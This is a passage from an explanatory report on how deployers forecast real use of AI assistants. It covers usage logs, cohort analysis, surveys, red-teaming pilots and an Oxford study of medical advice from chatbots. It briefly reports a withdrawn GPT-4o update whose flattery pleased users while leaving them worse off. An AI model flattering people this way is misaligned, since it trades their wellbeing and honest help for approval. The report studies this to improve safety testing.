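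Those figures are now dated. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026), classifies conversations by what they produce. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Across Claude as a whole, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations still account for roughly 30% of use. Programmers have probably moved much of their work from chat to Claude Code, so chat logs alone would understate how much coding people do with Claude.

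The date of a sample also affects the results. Earlier editions of the Index each used seven days of data, while the June edition sampled continuously. Personal use rose from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A deployer that sampled only that week would have expected far too many tax questions.

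### One product's logs as a guide to another

A company launching its first assistant has no logs of its own, and relying on a competitor's published mix of uses is risky because use can differ widely between assistants. Chatterji and colleagues put programming at 4.2% of ChatGPT use, compared with 33% in an earlier study of Claude. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the Claude figure covers only work-related conversations. Among work messages to ChatGPT in July 2025, technical help, which includes maths and data analysis as well as programming, made up just over 10%, about a third of Claude's share for programming alone.

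Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to differences between the two products' users. A product's features also affect what people ask for. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI improved ChatGPT's image generation, and stayed well above their earlier level. Other products also affect what people ask for, since people who can use a dedicated coding tool have less reason to paste code into a chat window.

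People can use even one company's products very differently. Anthropic compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork by rating how much people left to Claude's judgement in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of the difference arose because people produced different things with it, and the rest because they left more to Claude when producing the same kind of thing. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.

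People used more powerful models in Claude Code, but this explained only part of the gap. When Anthropic compared conversations that used its mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. So a deployer that moves a model from a chat window to a coding tool can expect people to supervise it less, even if they ask for the same things. The deployer would need to measure failure rates again, because a mistake that a user would have corrected in a chat may go unnoticed in the coding tool.

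Results can also differ between products within a single occupation. In a November 2026 study, Anthropic found that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of researchers' sessions in Claude and 48.1% in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

Published figures are also hard to compare because each company uses its own categories. OpenAI's 2025 study sorted messages into 24 kinds of request, and Anthropic's June report sorted conversations into more than 30 kinds of output. A 2024 study of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which Tamkin and colleagues cite, identified 25 categories. A request to explain an error in a spreadsheet formula could count as technical help in one scheme and as an explanation in another.

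It is also harder to tell from logs what people do with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with other software. Anthropic writes that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". Claude can now work for hours in Claude Code or Cowork after one instruction. A topic label for that instruction reveals little about which files Claude changed or which websites it visited, although most of the opportunities for failure arise in those actions. This is one reason Anthropic began classifying outputs as well as requests.

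### Public collections of conversations

Researchers outside the companies mostly rely on two public datasets, each with about a million conversations. WildChat comes from a public website that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, where users agreed to share their conversations for research. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models from different companies.

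Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in each, but otherwise the two datasets differed from each other and from Claude.ai. A large share of WildChat was requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test what models could do and where they would refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content.

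The way each group collected its data probably explains much of this. A site for comparing models attracts people who want to test them, and free access to GPT-4 attracts people who would otherwise have to pay for it. A deployer that used LMSYS-Chat-1M to forecast ordinary use would expect far too many provocations, though the dataset is useful as a source of material for red teaming.

The main advantage of public conversations is that anyone can read them. Researchers can check a classifier's labels against the text or replay the conversations through a new model. But a method that works on public conversations may fail on other conversations. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the outside groups tested their questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude's logs. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes to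 WildChat's larger share of casual and creative use.

This also weakens OpenAI's check of its own classifiers, which compared their labels with human labels on WildChat conversations. The classifiers may be just as accurate on ChatGPT messages, but the check does not show that. OpenAI could find out by asking some users to let people read and label their conversations.

### What logs leave out

Published figures leave out many of an assistant's users. Chatterji and colleagues excluded accounts on business and education plans, people who gave their age as under 18, anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and people who used ChatGPT without logging in. They also excluded deleted conversations and accounts that were closed or banned. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that leaving out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, probably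 makes business and technical use look smaller than it is. The fall in technical help from 13.5% to 4.6% may therefore reflect many people moving to Codex or a competitor's tool, rather than people wanting less help with code.

Some of these exclusions matter more for safety than for market research. Banned accounts include people whose misuse OpenAI detected, so removing them makes the published data understate misuse. Conversations that people delete may be more sensitive than those they keep. The companies' safety teams can examine some of the unpublished data, but outsiders who use the public figures to predict harm have a sample that omits many of the riskiest cases.

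Logs also stop at the end of the conversation, so they rarely show what people did with a reply. Chatterji and colleagues tried to fill part of this gap with a classifier that looks for signs of satisfaction or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, it was finding more than four times as many good exchanges as bad ones. It could not rate exchanges with no next message, and a person who stops writing may have solved the problem or given up.

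Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether an answer was right. The topic with the best ratio of good to bad exchanges was self-expression, which includes small talk and conversations about relationships. Flattery can please someone in such a conversation and still leave them worse off, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew. To learn about effects outside the conversation, a deployer has to ask people. Anthropic launched a survey of Claude users in April 2026 and linked the answers to usage data from mid-May to early June.

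Someone who asks an assistant about a tax rule, gets a wrong answer and never returns adds one message to the logs, while someone who finds it good at rewriting emails may add thousands. The logs therefore overstate demand for what the current model does well and understate demand for other things people would like it to do. For example, images and other media made up 2% of messages in July 2024, which gave little sign of the jump in image requests that came once ChatGPT became good at making pictures. Deployers face this problem whenever a new model has an ability that the old one lacked.

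Even a common use is easy to overlook if it is missing from the topic list. OpenAI's list includes "other" and "unclear", but most messages roughly fit another category. Someone might talk to ChatGPT every evening because they are lonely, and ask for a recipe, a tip for sleeping and a film to watch. The classifier would label these messages as cooking, health and information, and no label would record that the person wanted company.

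In one of the more disputed findings of the 2025 study, Chatterji and colleagues reported that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. An earlier ranking by Zao-Sanders, based on posts and articles about AI, put therapy and companionship first among all uses. Chatterji and colleagues reply that such posts are unlikely to be representative, and they are probably right. But their figure counts messages on a topic, not people who rely on ChatGPT for company. At the volume of June 2025, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

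Clio reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose what information it extracts from each conversation. If it extracts the task the user wanted done, it will group the lonely person's recipe request with other recipe requests.

### Watching a launch for unforeseen uses

Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected uses just after a release. In October 2024 it launched a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Staff had listed the risks and red-teamed the model beforehand, but they did not expect to have thought of everything. After the launch, they used Claude to identify conversations in which it had operated a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. The safety team used the resulting clusters to adjust its safeguards and to act against accounts that broke the rules.

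These safety runs have weaker privacy protection than the published research. They omit the minimum cluster size and the final check for private details so that small groups of offenders remain visible. Staff can also trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts access to a few authorised people, who can read conversations that appear to break its rules.

Tamkin and colleagues do not say which unforeseen uses of the computer feature they found, if any, so this case shows how a company can monitor a launch but not how well the monitoring works. They give more detail about the months before the US elections of November 2024. Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns and people impersonating officials, but most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also prohibit. As with GPT-3, the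 misuse the company found was more mundane than what it had prepared for, though more serious attempts may have been better hidden.

Clio has been most clearly useful for finding misuse that is visible only across many conversations. It identified a large group of accounts used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. The accounts formed a coordinated network producing spam, and Anthropic banned them. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a tester reading them one at a time before launch would have seen nothing wrong.

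The same logs can reveal errors in the tools that count failures. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers' flags with separate ratings of how worrying each conversation was. The classifiers flagged harmless exchanges about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes. A deployer that relied on those flags would have underestimated how common such role play was.

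Clio groups similar conversations, so a single extreme case is much harder for it to find. If one person used a newly launched feature to plan an attack, Clio would probably put the conversation in a larger cluster about something else.

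## Do surveys and early adopters foretell what later users do?

Usage logs describe people who already use an assistant, but a deployer also needs to know what people will do with it next year. Its first users can be a misleading guide. Later users may want different things, so the deployer has to find people like them and study them before they sign up. The first users may also change their own habits, so it has to keep measuring what they do.

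Both explanations are plausible for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues used first names to estimate the gender of its users. In the first few months, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names, but by June 2025, 48% did. People with typically feminine names send relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while those with masculine names ask more for technical help, information and images. The first users therefore differed from later ones. But the models also improved meanwhile, and people had time to find new uses for them.

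### Separating newcomers from changed habits

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold to 1.9 billion.

These totals do not show whether newcomers or existing users caused the shift. To find out, researchers group users into cohorts by when they signed up and follow each cohort over time. Suppose 50% of an assistant's messages are unrelated to work in its first year and 70% in its second, and newcomers send half of the second year's messages. The table shows two ways this increase could happen.

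| Share of messages unrelated to work | First year | Second year, if newcomers differ | Second year, if existing users change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who joined in the first year | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| People who joined in the second year | – | 90% | 70% |
| All users | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The overall share is the same in both cases, so only the cohort figures can distinguish them. A simple formula divides the rise between the two causes:

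*rise in the overall share = change among existing users + (newcomers' share of messages × gap between newcomers and existing users in the second year)*

If only newcomers differ, the rise is 0 + 0.5 × 40, or 20 percentage points. If only existing users change, the rise is 20 + 0, also 20 points. Real cases usually combine the two. For example, if existing users reached 66% and newcomers 74%, the change among existing users would account for 16 of the 20 points, and the gap between the two groups for the other four.

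Each new cohort of ChatGPT users sent a higher share of non-work messages than earlier ones, but the share also rose within every cohort. Changes within cohorts accounted for more than two thirds of the growth in non-work use. Among the earliest users in the comparison, the non-work share stayed very close to the share for all users. Use also became less work-related in every age group, so a change in users' ages cannot explain the shift.

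Messages per active ChatGPT user also grew over time in every sign-up cohort, and people who signed up earlier consistently sent more. But total use by the first cohort declined somewhat during 2023, then began to grow again in late 2024 and reached a new high. Someone forecasting from that cohort at the end of 2023 might have concluded that the novelty was wearing off.

Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages to better models and to users slowly discovering new things to do with them. A cohort comparison cannot easily separate these causes, because the models improve while the users gain experience. Personal experience cannot fully explain the shift towards non-work use, because newcomers had the least experience but the highest share of non-work messages. Changes in the product, or in what people had heard about it, probably contributed too.

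Some of the apparent change in habits may also come from people moving to products that the study left out. For example, when an employer buys a business plan, its staff may stop sending work messages from their personal accounts. The non-work share of messages from those accounts then rises, even if the staff use AI for the same things as before.

The sample of classified messages also begins late, in May 2024, almost 18 months after ChatGPT launched. The earliest group includes everyone who had joined by the end of that June, and ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users by late 2023. The results therefore do not show whether its first million users were typical of those who followed.

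The results suggest that, during the period they cover, existing users' behavior was a fairly good guide to what newcomers did at the same time, but a poor guide to what those existing users did a year later. A deployer in this position has more reason to worry about the age of its logs than about whether it has sampled the right people.

### How experience changes the use of agents

Experience also affects how closely people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, which asks for permission before each action unless users let it proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it do so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

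Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

If a deployer tests an agent's safety on beginners, it will mostly see people who check each command before it runs. Among experienced users, a harmful command is more likely to take effect before anyone notices it, so such commands will do more damage even if the model proposes them equally often in both groups.

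The comparison may exaggerate the effect of experience. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have trusted Claude more from the start, and more cautious users may have stopped long before reaching that total. Anthropic could check this by comparing the same people's early and late sessions. Anthropic notes that some of the increase may also come from users adjusting the default settings.

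Rapid growth in the number of users can hide changes among experienced ones. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A deployer that looked only at the median would have missed this growth in unsupervised work. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

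The mix of uses changed quickly as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In that period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%, and running or deploying software rose from 14% to 21%. These figures combine old and new users, so they do not show which group caused the change. New users may have contributed, since management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software.

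If later users know less about the tasks they attempt, the assistant will probably fail them more often. Claude rated how much each person seemed to know about the task and whether the session succeeded. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Because Claude made both judgements from the same transcript, a session that went well may have made the user look more expert.

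Expertise in this study means knowledge of the task, not programming skill, so an accountant who knows exactly what rules a script must follow can count as an expert without knowing how to write it. People outside software occupations had verified successes in 26% of sessions, close to the 30% for those in software. The failure rate might therefore change little if many more accountants began automating their own accounts, but it would probably rise if many more people tried unfamiliar work.

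### Counting people and counting messages

Surveys can reach people before they become users, but their results often seem to contradict usage logs. One reason is that surveys usually count people, while logs usually count messages or conversations.

For a November 2026 study, Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries how they use AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used it to look up information, 68% to get advice and 33% as a companion. But only 1.9% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's logs concerned relationships and personal reflection.

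Both figures can be right. Suppose 33% of an assistant's users ever seek companionship from it, and 6% of these users' messages are for that purpose. If these users send as many messages as other users, companionship makes up 0.33 × 0.06, or about 2%, of all messages. If they send twice as many as the average user, the share is about 4%.

The 6% is only an example, and the two sources cannot provide a real estimate. Gallup asked teenagers and young adults about AI in general, while OpenAI studied ChatGPT messages from adults of every age. OpenAI's topic labels also miss people who seek company while asking about something else. But the calculation shows that a low share of messages is not evidence that few people use an assistant for company.

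A company deciding whether to remove or change a model needs to know how many people rely on it, as OpenAI learned when it withdrew GPT-4o. To forecast harm, the company may also need to know what share of messages involve this reliance and how long each person has relied on the assistant.

Survey results also differ widely, depending on the respondents and the wording of the question. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports Pew Research Center results on emotional support and company. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) gives a figure for a broader range of emotional and social uses.

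| Survey | Respondents | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | US adults | Using chatbots for company | 4% |
| Pew | US adults | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew | US adults under 30 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 20% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | Significant emotional or social use of AI | 27% |
| Gallup | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

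Some of the differences come from the denominator. In Pew's survey, only 49% of respondents used chatbots, so the 10% who sought emotional support were about a fifth of chatbot users. Wording also affects the results, because someone who asks for advice after an argument may not think of the chatbot as company. A deployer could cite a recent survey to support a "companionship" forecast of either 4% or 33%.

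Results from one country may not apply to another. In the Gallup study, about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI at least once a day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and about 35% in Japan and Italy. Almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Polish users did. A company that surveyed only Americans would have underestimated how often young Brazilians use AI.

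### How accurately people report their own use

Even a well-worded survey question depends on people knowing what they do. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that compared self-reported digital media use with logs. Across 66 comparisons from 44 studies, the correlation was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in logged use.

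Individual errors often did not cancel out when self-reports were averaged across a group. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so a deployer cannot correct a survey by assuming that people always exaggerate or always understate their use.

Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hard to recall frequent, routine behaviour. Many uses of a phone are brief or happen alongside something else, so they leave no separate memory. Most of the studies concerned phones and social media, not AI assistants. People may remember a long conversation with an assistant better than a glance at a phone, but those who consult an assistant many times a day probably have the same trouble.

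People may be particularly bad at reporting the personal uses that deployers have had trouble forecasting. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a study in which people donated their chat histories and, before seeing any analysis of them, described how they used AI. They understated how often they asked for answers to subjective personal questions, which the paper calls "oracle" use, and overstated most other uses.

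When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses, they left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing their histories sorted into categories, 92% agreed the results were accurate. This suggests that many had forgotten these conversations or had not thought of them as a distinct use, though some may have been embarrassed to mention them. People willing to give researchers their chats may also have less to hide than most. If other users understate personal uses even more, a survey taken before launch could badly underestimate demand for personal advice.

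Surveys and logs can differ even when no one has misreported. Anthropic (2025) had a version of Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of these, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mostly did the tasks for them. In logs of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved collaboration and 49% involved Claude doing the work.

Anthropic suggests several explanations. The interviewees were not the same people as those in the logs, and they may have used different assistants for different jobs. They may have revised Claude's work after the chat ended, so that a task that looked fully delegated was shared. Or they may have overestimated their own involvement.

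Counting by task could also explain part of the gap. Someone who works with Claude on one long report and hands over three quick emails might tell an interviewer that they mainly collaborate, but three of their four tasks would count as delegated. The deployer would need interviews and logs from the same people to tell these explanations apart.

### What people say they will do

Before a first launch, a deployer can ask people only about future use, which is harder for them to report than past use. Marketing researchers have long compared what people say they will buy with what they later buy. In *When do purchase intentions predict sales?* (2007), Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta made this comparison for a wide range of products and found that intentions matched purchases better for existing products than for new ones, over short periods than over long ones, and for specific brands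 than for whole categories. Intentions were also a better guide to whether people would try a product than to its total sales.

These conditions are unfavourable for a company launching the first product of its kind. In 2022, most people would have had to imagine a general assistant to say whether they would use one, and they could not have known what it would be good at a year later. A company releasing a new version of an assistant can expect better answers, because people know the product. Even then, knowing that people intend to use the new version does little to predict which requests they will make or how often.

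People's general hopes for AI are an even weaker guide to their behaviour. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans for its Anthropic Public Record series, asking them to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Almost half chose curing diseases, while therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular. Yet in Pew's survey, one in ten adults already used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

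Someone can use a chatbot for comfort and still think that curing cancer matters more, so these results are compatible. But a deployer that planned its safety tests around the public's hopes would have given emotional support very little attention. The same survey found that, for most kinds of work task, a majority did not want AI involved in their own jobs. That could also be a poor forecast, because employers often decide which tools their staff use, and people may change their minds after trying them.

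### What surveys and interviews add to logs

Surveys and interviews are still useful because they can show why people use an assistant. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025. In total, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers.

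Many people began by talking about productivity, but gave other reasons when the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible. Some who wanted AI to handle their email, for example, really wanted more time with their families. Logs would show their email requests but not the reason for them. A deployer that knows the reason can guess what else they might want, such as help with appointments or household paperwork.

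The interviewer also asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. This question can reveal demand that does not appear in logs because the current model cannot meet it. About 19% of interviewees said that AI had not yet delivered what they wanted. Their answers give the deployer more uses to test, but do not predict how often they would use an improved model.

Interviews can also cover what happens after a chat ends. One person in South Korea described talking to Claude more while a friendship was becoming strained, and then losing the friend. The chat logs might have shown only friendly conversations. About 29% of interviewees had personally seen unreliable answers hinder good decisions, and 5% had seen someone, perhaps themselves, become emotionally dependent on AI.

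Interview results also depend on how researchers count the answers. When Anthropic gave each interview a single label for what AI had done for the person so far, emotional support accounted for 6%. When it counted everyone who discussed emotional support as a benefit anywhere in the interview, the figure was 16%. Someone who mainly valued help with code but also found comfort in talking to the AI would be counted only in the second figure.

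The large number of interviews does not make them representative. Everyone who took part already used Claude and was willing to talk to it about AI. Anthropic says that early adopters probably make up a larger share of Claude's users than of the general population. The interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have made the answers more positive, and some people may have been reluctant to criticise Claude to a version of itself. The study can uncover reasons and harms that a deployer had not thought of, but the deployer should not use its percentages directly to forecast what new users will do.

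People can also describe their use of competing products, which a company's own logs don't record. Artists and musicians in the 2025 interviews with professionals talked about AI tools for making images and music, although Claude produces neither. These conversations help a company anticipate what people might ask its assistant to do if it added the same features.

Of these methods, only surveys of the general public reach people who do not use AI. The Anthropic Public Record found that about 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. These users were more likely than other people to be young, male, urban, employed and university-educated. Nearly two thirds described themselves as early users of new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

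Anthropic suggests that these heavy users' views may show what the wider public will think as more people adopt AI. They were less worried than the public about every harm on the survey's list, but Anthropic acknowledges that this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Similarly, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI. Using AI may reassure people, or people who are already less worried may be more willing to use it. The survey company could find out which by questioning the same non-users again after some have started using AI.

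## What can tests with recruited people show before launch?

A deployer can recruit people to try an assistant before release instead of asking them how they would use it. It can hire experts and red teamers to look for faults, give ordinary people set tasks, or let them use the product as they like for several weeks. Each method still requires the deployer to make some assumption about real use.

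| Test | What it can reveal | What the deployer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and red teams look for faults | Ways in which the model can fail | Which risks matter, and how many users will run into them |
| Ordinary people do set tasks | How often people fail to get what they need from the model | Which tasks people will bring, and how often |
| Ordinary people use the product freely for weeks | What people choose to ask, and what habits they form | That the recruits resemble later users and behave normally while researchers watch |

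### Red teaming as a forecast of use

Red teamers and ordinary testers can behave very differently with the same product because they have different instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared them in a pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning trips.

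NIST (2025) told its red teamers to "break" the applications' safeguards, for example by getting a meal planner to include an ingredient that the user had ruled out. It told ordinary testers to plan a meal to suit their own diet and to stop when they had the information they needed. It also put a short list of fixed prompts to each application. It then scored the risk from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. Its report gives these examples:

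| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Ordinary testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide got its worst score with ordinary testers and the meal planner got its worst on the fixed prompts, so neither red teaming nor fixed prompts reliably gave the most cautious estimate. The scores are only roughly comparable, because those from the human tests also include the testers' own ratings.

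A red team's success rate is a particularly poor guide to how often users will see a failure. Suppose 20% of a red team's attacks succeed. If one real conversation in 10,000 is an attack of the same kind, 0.002% of conversations will end in a successful attack. If one in 100 is, 0.2% will. The red team's results do not help the deployer choose between these forecasts, because its members were told to attack the model. NIST expects large tests with ordinary people to fill this gap by showing what content they come across, how often it helps or harms them, and who is affected.

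Red teams can still notice an unplanned use, as happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's safety testing, describes work by more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They tested the model in four phases from early March to late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tried single exchanges with an unfinished version. In the last, 65 people held longer spoken conversations through the iPhone app.

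During early testing, which also included users inside the company, OpenAI saw people use language that suggested they were forming a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these remarks were harmless, but wrote that it needed to find out how such effects might develop over longer periods and among more varied users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash when OpenAI removed GPT-4o a year later, quotes a user who knew the model as a character called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". OpenAI had identified the right risk, but it could not estimate from a few testers' remarks how many people would become attached or how strongly. The red teamers' work also covered anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as a person, so some of them may have been pretending to be attached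 to see how the model would respond.

Expert testers can also raise a concern that the company then overrules, as OpenAI did before releasing its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

The most detailed test of ordinary people with set tasks comes from the University of Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem.

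Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night out. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered. They then answered two questions:

- Which service does the patient need? The five options ranged from self-care to an ambulance, and the three doctors had agreed on the right one.
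- Which medical conditions did you consider? Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers.

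Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same two questions. The table compares the models' answers with those of the people who used them.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | |
| Model alone named one | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
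| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right service** | | | |
| Model alone chose it | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were about as good as the control group at choosing a service. They were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions in the detailed results, though the paper's abstract describes them only as "no better". The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also better at naming the most serious conditions.

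A deployer that had tested only the models would have expected them to miss the relevant conditions about 5% of the time, but more than 65% of the people using the models missed them. The deployer would have underestimated this failure rate even if it had known exactly how many users would ask for medical advice.

### Where the correct answers were lost

The loss happened in two stages. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the doctors' text, but in only about 69% when they talked with a participant, a drop of about 26 percentage points. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a further drop of at least 34 points.

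The first loss happened largely because people left out important details. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

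The models made mistakes too. Two people described to GPT-4o a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would probably have asked the second person about this. In another conversation, a model recommended calling the Australian emergency number.

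The second loss occurred after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Part of this loss probably comes from the scoring, because a longer list has more chances of including a correct condition.

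Participants were not ill and earned only £2.25, so some may not have tried very hard. But the control group did the same task on the same terms and named more of the right medical conditions, so low effort cannot easily explain why the chatbot users did worse. Real patients have more reason to take care, although pain and worry could make it harder for them to describe their symptoms.

### Benchmarks and simulated patients

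Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it.

The model's exam score was higher than the participants' score in 56 of 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten scenarios and two questions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave a correct answer. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so a deployer could not have corrected the forecast by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam results, or used those results to tell which scenarios would give people the most trouble.

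The second test replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a person who had the symptoms in the scenario and no medical knowledge. It consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right service in 57.3%. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or none did.

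A simulation could overestimate everyone's performance and still show which scenarios were hardest. To check this, the researchers fitted a line relating the simulated scores to the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better in one scenario than in another, real people did too, while a slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores didn't help predict the human ones.

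| Slope, with margin of error | Right service | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation only weakly predicted which service people would choose, and it did not predict which conditions they would name. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate relationship in some cases, but not a close one. The result also applies to only one way of simulating patients, with one model playing the patients.

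### Evidence from newer models

The study used models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would do any better. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an assistant can avoid much of the first loss by asking more questions.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to an AI agent in the Fitbit app that ran on Google's Gemini. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

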